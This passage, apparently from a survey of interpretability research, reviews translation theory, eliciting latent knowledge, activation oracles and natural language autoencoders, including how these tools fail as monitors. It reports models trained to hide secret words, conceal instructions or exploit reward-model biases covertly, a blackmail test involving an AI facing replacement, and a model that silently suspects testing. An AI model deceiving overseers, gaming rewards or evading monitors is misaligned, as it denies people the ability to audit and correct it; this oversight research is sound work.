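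Trained networks have the same problem. When a network is very small and computes logical functions, a computer can check every candidate explanation of it. Many different circuits reproduce the network's behaviour, one circuit can be interpreted in several ways, and several different algorithms can fit the same network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a stricter test, in which a faithful explanation must match the network's activations at every layer as well as its output. This would distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, since both give the right sum but compute it through different intermediate activations. It would not distinguish "and" from "or" in the example above. An exact copy of the weights would also pass the test without explaining anything.

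Some of these ambiguities are harmless. If two explanations make the same predictions for every input and intervention, an overseer can use either. An ambiguity is dangerous when the explanations match only on the cases someone has tested. For example, "refuses harmful requests" and "refuses requests that look like the harmful ones in its training" may fit the same experiments but predict different behaviour once the model is in use.

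### Quine and Davidson

W. V. O. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that translation between human languages is never fully determined. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", since all of these are present whenever one is. The linguist can't settle the matter by pointing twice and asking whether this is the same gavagai as that, because a linguist who translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" can translate the speaker's word for "same" as "belongs with". Quine concluded that two translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, with no fact about which is right.

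Interpretability researchers have more evidence than the linguist, because they can read and change every number in the network. Quine would still have thought this insufficient, because he held that even all the physical facts do not determine a single correct translation. If he was right, "spider" is not the only correct translation of the direction in Claude. But his argument applies equally to what one English speaker means by "rabbit", so it gives no reason to think that machines are especially hard to translate. It also does not show that any representation is alien, in the sense of having no acceptable translation, because it implies that a representation has many.

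Donald Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) bears more directly on alien representations. He argued that to recognise a creature as having a language, an interpreter must work out what it believes and means, which requires assuming that it is right about most things. If the attempt fails completely, the interpreter has no grounds for calling the noises a language, so evidence that a language is untranslatable would be equally good evidence that it is not a language.

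This argument, if sound, counts against the possibility of a model whose representations are all untranslatable. Pierucci and colleagues don't claim that such a model exists, since they expect a large overlap with human concepts in models that learn mostly from human text. Davidson also discussed partial failures of translation, and thought that nobody could clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. For example, the "animal" dimension that Mahner and colleagues found in an image classifier was high for cages and low for some animals. The classifier may have an unusual concept, or it may have the concept "animal" and be wrong about cages. Similarly, someone could redescribe any candidate for X as a familiar concept plus some odd mistakes. The redescription is less convincing the more mistakes it requires, particularly if the supposed mistakes help the model get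 right answers.

Davidson was writing about language and belief, and a network's representation requires neither. It only has to track something and affect later computation. Researchers can measure the effect without a translation, but tracking is harder to establish. Every activation depends on the input, so it trivially tracks whichever inputs produce it. To show that it tracks anything more, researchers need an independent description of what it tracks, which is already a partial translation. If people could say nothing about a candidate representation, they could not tell it apart from a direction that controls the size of the activations and represents nothing. A persuasive case would be a representation that people could partly describe, with evidence that the description leaves out something the model uses.

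Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He imagined people whose mental age never passes nine. They could talk and would know many things, but they could not understand general relativity, and other people would know what they were missing. Similarly, some other beings might understand things that ordinary adults cannot. The example explains how a concept could be beyond a whole group's reach, but it does not establish whether ordinary adults have such a limit.

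### Explanatory Optimism

Explanatory Optimism is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's name for the conjecture that human understanding has no such limit for a certain class of intelligences. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence, and in its weak form, most of it. They don't define the class or argue that either form is true, but they think mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak form. They say that if someone refuted it, researchers in the field should consider working on something else. Pierucci and colleagues would continue their work, since their methods don't require every representation to have a translation.

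The conjecture draws on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, and the physicist David Deutsch has argued that people are universal explainers in a similar way. But running a program is different from understanding it. Llama 3.1 8B uses roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations to process one token. A person doing one operation a second with pencil and paper would produce the next token in about 500 years, but might still not understand why it was the right one.

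The weak form also needs a measure of "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained, but an explanation can account for a high share and still leave out what matters, as Bushnaq's estimate for sparse autoencoders suggests.

Evidence about particular features can support the conjecture more easily than refute it. Each successful translation rules out one possible untranslatable concept, but if people can't translate a feature now, they may still do so later with a better tool or teacher. There would be no confirmed untranslatable concepts today whether the conjecture was true or false. To refute it, someone would need both a feature that nobody could explain and an argument about the limits of human understanding.

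Strong optimism also assumes that people have sufficient time, memory aids, other tools and concise explanations. Overseers rarely have that much time. Someone who has to decide this month whether a model is safe to release can't use a concept that takes ten years to learn, even though that concept is not alien.

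## Training a translator on questions with known answers

Overseers who have no time to decode a model's representations by hand could train another network to do it. This network would take in the model's activations and a question in English. Overseers would train it on questions whose answers people already know, then use it for questions that people cannot answer. But a network can learn to answer every training question correctly without learning to report what the model represents.

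### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. The vault has a camera, and an AI system operates the vault's many devices for stopping thieves. The system's predictor takes recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

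Footage can look good even when something has gone wrong. A complicated sequence of actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond that is no longer there. To predict this footage correctly, the predictor must represent the fake or the tampering somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues call such information latent knowledge, because the prediction depends on it but the footage does not show it. In the simplest case, the predictor represents a concept anyone can understand, such as "the diamond is gone", in an unfamiliar code.

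An obvious way to get at latent knowledge is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal state. People write down the answers for simple cases where they are sure what happened, and training adjusts the reporter to match them. The reporter could learn to do this in two ways.

A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. Suppose the predictor represents what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and picks the phrase that fits. A human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

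| What happens | Predicted footage | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief openly takes it | Empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes | No |

Let z be the predictor's internal state, v(z) the footage and actions, B(v) what a person would believe after seeing v, and T(z) the direct translation. The training labels are B(v(z)), and people label only the cases they get right, where B(v(z)) = T(z). Both reporters therefore make no errors in training and score equally. If people sometimes mislabel cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

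### Better labels and simpler reporters

Christiano and colleagues examine a series of fixes and look for any conceivable case in which each would fail. Such a counterexample shows that a fix is not guaranteed to work, though it might still work in practice.

One fix is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find, and the operator exploits flaw 9. A viewer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this viewer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

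The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough viewer who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter matches the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does. It would still fail if the AI system corrupted the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows. AI assistants could first teach people more physics so that they could label harder cases. But ordinary training might find useful regularities far more efficiently than any process that people can follow, so the predictor could still rely on facts that people haven't learned.

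Another fix changes what training rewards. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of what people believe and how they reason, whereas a direct translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor. Developers could therefore train the reporter to minimise

errors on labelled cases + λ × complexity of the reporter

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Since neither reporter makes errors, training should favour the simpler one.

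This works only if translation is simple. Simulating a person is equally complex however large the predictor becomes, but translation gets more complex the further the predictor's concepts are from human ones. Counting the people in a room is easy if the predictor represents solid objects, but the translation gets longer as the concepts move from objects to molecules, atoms or fields, and at some point the human simulator becomes simpler. A penalty on computing time has a similar weakness, though Christiano and colleagues find it more hopeful, because a direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed.

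A mismatch of concepts also blocks a more radical fix, in which people adopt the predictor's model of the world and use it to label difficult cases. The best model for predicting footage may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", in which case people who adopted it would not know how to answer the question. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches, where people would not recognise the model's concepts as abstractions at all, than about neat ones such as atoms against objects. If Wentworth and Lorell are right that capable learners represent natural latents explicitly, which their theorem does not guarantee, everyday objects should be fairly easy to find and the translation should stay short.

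Christiano and colleagues wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which later ran a competition for new ideas. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal that uses pairs of situations with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has hacked the camera to make it look safe. A human simulator must answer both the same way, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers differ between the two. A reporter might earn that reward by responding to some irrelevant difference between the situations. However, pairs with identical inputs and different internal states are also a good test for existing translators.

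### LatentQA

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained something close to a reporter for real language models. A language model writes an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and a conversation in which an assistant follows it. It also writes questions and answers about the assistant. The model under study processes the instruction and conversation. The researchers take its activations from one layer and put them into an early layer of a second copy of the model, called the verbalizer. They then ask the verbalizer one of the questions, such as what the assistant's tone is, and train it to give the known answer.

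Some examples use only activations from the conversation, not the instruction, so the verbalizer has to detect the instruction from its effect on later positions.

The known answers describe the text researchers gave the target model, which is not quite the same as what the model represents. If the model ignored part of an instruction, the training answer would still mention that part. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists generalisation among LatentQA's difficulties, since a verbalizer trained on tones and personas may not work on anything else.

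### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, tested how far this kind of training generalises when the training tasks are more varied. An activation oracle is a verbalizer that should answer any question about any activations from its target model. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, one placeholder for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the activation from the target model, an early layer of the oracle replaces h with

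h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

where the double bars mean length. If h has length 20 and v has length 5, for example, the oracle multiplies v by four before adding it. The rescaling lets the oracle take in activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without separate settings for each.

The training set has about a million examples of three types:

- questions about an assistant's instructions, taken from LatentQA
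- yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement is true
- a prediction task, in which the oracle sees the activations from 1 to 20 tokens and has to produce the 1 to 20 tokens that came just before or after them.

The prediction task supplies about 600,000 of the examples and needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any text. Training an oracle for the small model Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one graphics processor.

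The main tests used models that researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. In one, 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had each learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The word was not in the text, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B had learned to obey encoded instructions and conceal them. The oracle identified the instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method of that kind. In two of three such tests, the oracles matched or beat the best method that uses only a model's outputs.

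Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave each model only the sentence "My name is" followed by a name. When asked for details such as that person's favourite food or sport, the oracles for open models were right about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for a model with no training as an oracle. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35 per cent of the time. The fine-tuned models themselves answered such questions correctly more than 80 per cent of the time, so the oracles missed most of what the models had learned. The oracles also gave confident answers when they were wrong, because they had not been trained to express doubt.

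These are real successes on information that was missing from the text. In the tests on secrets, though, the researchers wrote two versions of each question, used separate prompts to choose the better one, and reported its results. A single wording fixed in advance might have done worse.

### Answers from the verbalizer's own knowledge

A verbalizer can succeed as a human simulator does, by recovering the text that the target model was processing and then answering as any well-informed reader of that text would. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether verbalizers do this. Privileged information here means information available from a model's internal states but not from its input or its answers.

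The first test was a standard one that earlier work had used as evidence that verbalizers read activations. The target model processes text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. A LatentQA verbalizer based on Llama 3.1 8B was right 64 per cent of the time across six types of fact. An ordinary copy of the model, given the text and the question but no activations, also scored 64 per cent. With Ministral 8B, the ordinary copy scored 68 per cent and the verbalizer 61 per cent.

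Li and colleagues then trained a network to reconstruct the original text from a whole layer of activations. When they gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary copy of Llama, it again averaged about 64 per cent. Reconstructing the text internally would therefore be enough to explain the verbalizer's score, though this result does not prove that the verbalizer does so.

To separate what the two models knew, they fine-tuned the target model on facts about fictional people and left the verbalizer unchanged. In one version the facts fitted the names, so a person's country, for example, was one where the name is common. In another they shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third both the names and the facts were made up. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers over six attributes, such as country and favourite food.

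| Facts that the target model learned | Verbalizer with activations | Ordinary model with text only |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | 33 | 15 |
| Shuffled facts | 4 | 1 |
| Invented names and facts | 0 | 0 |

The verbalizer did well only when the answer could be guessed from the name. Part of its lead over the ordinary model in the first row probably comes from its tendency to give short answers, since only the first 20 tokens were scored.

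When Li and colleagues also taught the verbalizer the invented facts, its average score rose to 24 per cent. They then gave it activations from a target model that had never learned those facts. A faithful translator should have had nothing to report, but the verbalizer still averaged 27 per cent. Each attribute had at most ten possible values in these experiments, so guessing accounts for some of both scores. Even so, whether the target model had learned the facts apparently made no difference.

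The zeros in the table are harder to interpret, because a model can recall a fact when asked without that fact being present in its activations when it reads a name. In the cases where Li and colleagues could train a probe, the probe did about as well as the verbalizer. Activation oracles have done better than the older verbalizer on shuffled facts, so more varied training seems to help, though 14 per cent is still low.

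### Answers from nearby text

More than half of an oracle's training is spent predicting the words near an activation, so it gets a lot of practice at recovering text. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) call recovering text in this way text inversion. They tested the published oracles on Qwen3 models doing tasks that matter for safety, and designed several tests in which nearby text would not help.

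The clearest test used 25 pairs of puzzles. One puzzle in each pair was complete and the other left out something essential, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The researchers gave the oracle the activations at neutral phrases the model wrote while working on the puzzles, such as "That means we only need to". They also inserted the exact words the model had written for the complete puzzle into its run on the incomplete one, so that the words were the same in both cases but the model's internal state differed. There were 54 phrases in all.

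| Puzzle | Words at the tested positions | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own | 78% |
| Incomplete | Copied from the complete case | 57% |

When the words were identical, the oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 cases. It correctly named the missing information at most once. Its answers evidently depended on the words rather than the model's state, which is how a human simulator would respond to identical footage.

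In another test, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem just before the model gave it. It kept predicting 10 and 12, whether the answer was 138 or −8369. The right number may have ranked high among the oracle's candidates, but Jakkli and colleagues did not check this.

They also used moral dilemmas in which a hint about the user's opinion reliably changed the model's answer, but the model's chain of thought never mentioned the hint. The score was the chance that the oracle would rate an answer influenced by the hint as more suspect than one that wasn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The oracle scored about 0.60 with activations from the whole response. A probe scored 0.77 on the same activations, but the researchers tested it on its own training examples, which inflates its score.

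The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a model stops and reconsiders while reasoning. Its answer was both correct and specific for about 10 per cent of 2,300 such moments. The figure fell to about 5 per cent after the researchers removed cases that a model could answer from the preceding text. They then took examples the oracle had got right and edited the earlier reasoning so that the model reconsidered for a different reason. The oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases, and all eight answers repeated a keyword from just before the tested position.

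Many of the oracle's answers were too vague to check. A judge model classed 49.4 per cent of responses as generic, for example those saying that the target model was uncertain about its calculations. Other answers were specific but absurd. While the target model worked on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

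One result does show an oracle reading something beyond the text. Jakkli and colleagues steered a model very weakly with a vector for "pirate", so that its output hardly changed. The oracle detected the change, but a language model that read the output did not.

### What a valid test needs

A correct answer is evidence of translation only if the verbalizer could not have found it elsewhere. The conference version of Jakkli and colleagues' *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* proposes two standard checks: using tasks that text inversion cannot solve, and running the same verbalizer without activations. The second check matters because training a verbalizer can change what it will say. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Qwen3 normally censors, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them.

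If the text stays fixed and only the target model changes, neither the text nor the verbalizer's own knowledge can explain a difference in the verbalizer's output. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran this test on copies of four models fine-tuned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". They used verbalizers from natural language autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct activations instead of answering questions. Given activations from the same prompt, the verbalizers named a copy's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. The test may still be easier than most real audits, because fine-tuning a model to hide one word can leave a strong and constant trace in its activations, much as steering does.

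The target model and the verbalizer should each have learned some facts that the other has not. Li and colleagues also suggest using questions that the two models answer differently. If the verbalizer switches to the target model's answer when given the target's activations, it is probably reading them.

When a verbalizer fails, a probe can serve as a control, because if the probe cannot find the information in the activations either, the verbalizer may have had nothing to read. A probe can also show where a verbalizer goes wrong. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to name the concept they were trained on, although a probe can still find it inside them. The oracles usually sound confident when they fail. Disabling some of their later layers makes them name the concept again, so the failure lies in turning the representation into words.

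Passing all of these checks would show that a verbalizer reads information from activations. A translation must also preserve how the model uses that information. Testing this requires an intervention, such as the swap of "spider" for "ant", and none of the question-and-answer scores above measures it.

Some of the faults look fixable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* trains oracles on text that the target model produced and on questions that text inversion cannot answer. It reports modest but significant reductions in vagueness and invented detail.

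Researchers can score a verbalizer only on questions whose answers they know, so better training data will not remove the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues identified. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this kind of training also requires some independent knowledge of what the activations contain, and that researchers rely on generalisation for everything else. A verbalizer could pass every test on hidden words and invented biographies and still behave like a human simulator on questions that no person can answer.

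The training answers also contain only things people already know how to say, so they include no example of an activation that available phrases fail to describe. Given a learnable concept or an alien representation, a verbalizer would probably produce the nearest familiar description, as the translator built by Andreas and colleagues had to. An oracle that never learned to express doubt could give that description as confidently as a correct one.

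## Translating activations into text and back

In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one network, the verbalizer, describes an activation in English, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the copy is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the activation's information. Training the verbalizer this way requires no questions or known answers, so it can use any activation, including ones whose content nobody knows. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

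### The round trip

Both networks start as copies of the target model, which stays unchanged. Researchers take an activation h from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length one. The verbalizer's prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder. The activation, multiplied by a fixed number, replaces the list of numbers that normally represents the placeholder. The verbalizer then writes an explanation z of four or five short passages.

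The reconstructor reads z inside another fixed prompt. It has only the target model's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a learned conversion step that turns its last activation into the reconstruction R(z). Training tries to make the average squared error as small as possible:

‖h − R(z)‖²

A plain copy of the target model has not been trained on activations in place of words, so it writes nonsense when given one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training the verbalizer and reconstructor on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, a step called a warm start. Opus 4.5 reads texts cut off at random points and summarises what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the cut. The verbalizer learns to write each summary from the activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Opus 4.5 sees only the text, so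 at this stage the verbalizer is learning to reproduce Opus 4.5's guesses.

The main training then updates both networks at once. Each explanation comes with the activation the reconstructor should produce from it, so an algorithm can adjust the reconstructor's weights to reduce the error. The verbalizer's update uses reinforcement learning, with −‖h − R(z)‖² as the reward. For the open models, the verbalizer generates several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. If three explanations lead to errors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, for example, the third becomes more likely and the first less likely.

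Nothing in this reward requires readable text. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the verbalizer's training maximises the average of

−‖h − R(z)‖² − β × D_KL(V ‖ V₀)

where V is the verbalizer's set of probabilities for the next token, V₀ is the set it had just after the warm start, and D_KL measures how far apart they are. The number β sets the size of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, use 0.01. The penalty keeps the writing close to the style of Claude's summaries, but it does not check whether the explanations are true.

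### How much of the activation survives

The usual score for an NLA is the fraction of variance explained. If h̄ is the average activation, the score is

1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose half of all activations are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1). Always guessing the average, (0.5, 0.5), gives a squared error of 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for the first and (0.6, 0.8) for the second, the error is 0.4 and the score is 0.2. If it returns (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), the error falls to 0.08 and the score rises to 0.84.

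After the warm start, NLAs typically score between 0.3 and 0.4. In the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, reinforcement learning raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8. The remaining variance could be noise, detail that does not fit in a few passages, or something that words convey badly, and the score does not show which.

The method takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. The Claude verbalizers write about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every position in a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens.

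Auditors can save most of that by choosing which positions to read. Torrielli and colleagues generated 4.7 million explanations and checked which ones mentioned the threat an auditor would be looking for. They then ranked positions using only the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or the formatting around it. On three of four datasets, reading the top 5 per cent of positions was at least 95.8 per cent as likely to produce a relevant explanation as reading all of them. The fourth dataset, which covers lying, required reading more positions.

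Anyone can now try the method on two open models, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, on the website Neuronpedia. Lin and Chanin (2026) warn users in *Natural Language Autoencoders* that the explanations can be wrong.

### Changing a rabbit to a mouse

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually continues with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of its activations at the line break, before the model wrote the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

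They changed every part of that explanation that bore on the rhyme, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor converted both versions into activations, and subtracting the original from the edited one gave a direction Δ. They then steered the model at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

If h has length 20 and α is 0.5, for example, this adds a vector of length 10. When α was 0.5 or higher, the line no longer ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were broken, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

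The model was evidently using something in that activation to plan its rhyme, but the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem because its edited explanations did not name any number. A system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers would be penalised, and steered with the resulting vector at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector.

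The original behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) also question whether the experiment reveals a belief about rewards. The vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state could then be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards one kind of answer.

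### Suspicions the model does not mention

A safety test is less informative if the model behaves well only because it suspects a test. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects one, but it may also do so without writing it. In one simulation, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a way to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him in one transcript, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. Yet an explanation of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

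To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took activations from 50 random tokens in the model's responses in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if a grader model found a sign in any of the explanations that Claude recognised a test. For comparison, they used 50 transcripts of ordinary work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Two were flagged, both conversations about designing evaluations.

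On 10 of 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports some individual rates, including 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1 per cent on real conversations from users who had agreed to share them.

Such rates are sensitive to rare errors because one explanation is enough to flag a transcript. If the 50 explanations were independent and each had a 0.6 per cent chance of falsely mentioning testing, 26 per cent of transcripts would be flagged. The low rate on real conversations makes such errors less likely, but text that looks like a benchmark might lead the verbalizer to mention tests more often.

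Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried to change how strongly the model suspected a test. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, the measured rate of suspicion fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance. Steering with a vector for "this is a test" raised the rate on six evaluations, and steering the other way lowered it. However, the verbalizer was reading activations that contained the added vector and may simply have reported it, which weakens the evidence that steering changed the model's suspicion.

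These results show that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that it need not be a belief about being tested, since a state that tracked artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would change in much the same way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure for comparing evaluations or conditions, and warn that a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. The method can also miss obvious cases. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than Claude's own writing did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens rarely came from the relevant passage.

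### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

NLAs also helped an AI agent with a harder task, which was to work out why a model was misbehaving. Researchers had deliberately misaligned the model, a version of Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the systems that grade answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in its grading.

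Anthropic reports that, without access to the target model's training data, auditors won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA's explanations described this as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the underlying motive.

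The NLA's own training data did not mention the Oxford study, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, which had already learned about it. The activation may only have prompted the verbalizer to recall the study. This may not matter to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it weakens the evidence that the motive was present in the activations. The choice of layer also mattered, since an NLA trained on a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not the idea of reward-model bias.

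Bazzani and Mossing offer newer evidence by testing whether NLA explanations reveal information that a model uses but cannot easily report. They gave Qwen3-8B essays, blog posts and extracts from old books, and asked it for the writer's native language, the writer's age or the period of the book. They also had it answer the same questions from NLA explanations of its own activations at four to eight random positions in each text. With almost all 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate with the explanations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much more from the text alone, so this test suits only models of roughly Qwen's ability.

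### Useful explanations full of false claims

NLA explanations often contain confabulations: fluent, specific claims that are false. The rabbit explanation, for instance, included the quote "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Haiku 4.5 to split explanations from the Opus 4.6 NLA into separate claims about the text and check each one.

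Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details. For a passage on Korean history, an explanation might correctly identify the dynasty but name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the explanations of nearby tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers trust repeated themes more than single statements.

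In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined all four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the NLAs' explanations either contradicted the text or had no support in it. Yet a judge model that saw only an explanation picked the text's real continuation out of ten options at least 96 per cent of the time.

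One example shows how an explanation can be both useful and wrong. In the original text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of a performer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. In the explanation, his real name is first Kristopher Ellis, then his last name is Gellell, and then he is called Tracy Ellzell. A reader of the explanation would correctly learn that the passage gives someone's real name, but would get the name wrong.

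Deleting a true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more, on average, than deleting a false one, so the reconstruction score somewhat favors true claims. Yet the confabulation rate stayed roughly flat during training, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had thought it might fall. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the reconstructions improved. The two groups measured confabulation differently and used different models, but neither found that better reconstruction made the explanations more truthful.

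Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which can give the verbalizer no credit for a true and informative explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and an explanation correctly describes it as horizontal. This rules out half of the possibilities, but the two that remain average to zero, so any single guess of length one still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no explanation.

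Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards explanations that help it remove the noise. In the example, "horizontal" helps because it rules out vertical activations that the noisy copy might otherwise suggest. The explanations remained about as useful, while the share of contradicted or unsupported claims fell from 78–84 per cent to 61–73 per cent.

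Rewarding true claims directly also helps, if researchers do it briefly. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward from a judge model for the last 50 rounds of training, which raised the share of true claims among those that could be checked against the text. When they used the reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. The reward also did not cover claims about the model's inner state, because the judge could not check them.

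### What the reconstruction depends on

The results on confabulation suggest that an explanation can score well even when its details are wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested this on the NLA Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. The score in the table measures how closely the direction of the reconstruction matches that of the original activation. It is 1 for an exact match and 0 when reconstructions are paired with the wrong activations.

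| Change to the explanation | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.75 |
| Hide function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide the content words | 0.04 |

The reconstructor depends on the explanation's general meaning but not its exact wording. To test whether it depends on particular facts, Dingeto had a language model replace one specific claim at a time with a false alternative, leaving the rest unchanged. The reconstruction was counted as depending on a claim if this lowered the score by more than 0.05. Only about 2 per cent of 1,517 claims met that threshold, and about 4 per cent met a lower threshold of 0.02.

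The true share is probably higher. A similar test detected only 28 per cent of the topics that the activation was known to contain. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the corrected figure would be about 7.5 per cent. Explanations also tend to repeat information, so changing one claim may leave the same information elsewhere in the text. In the rabbit experiment, by contrast, the researchers changed every mention.

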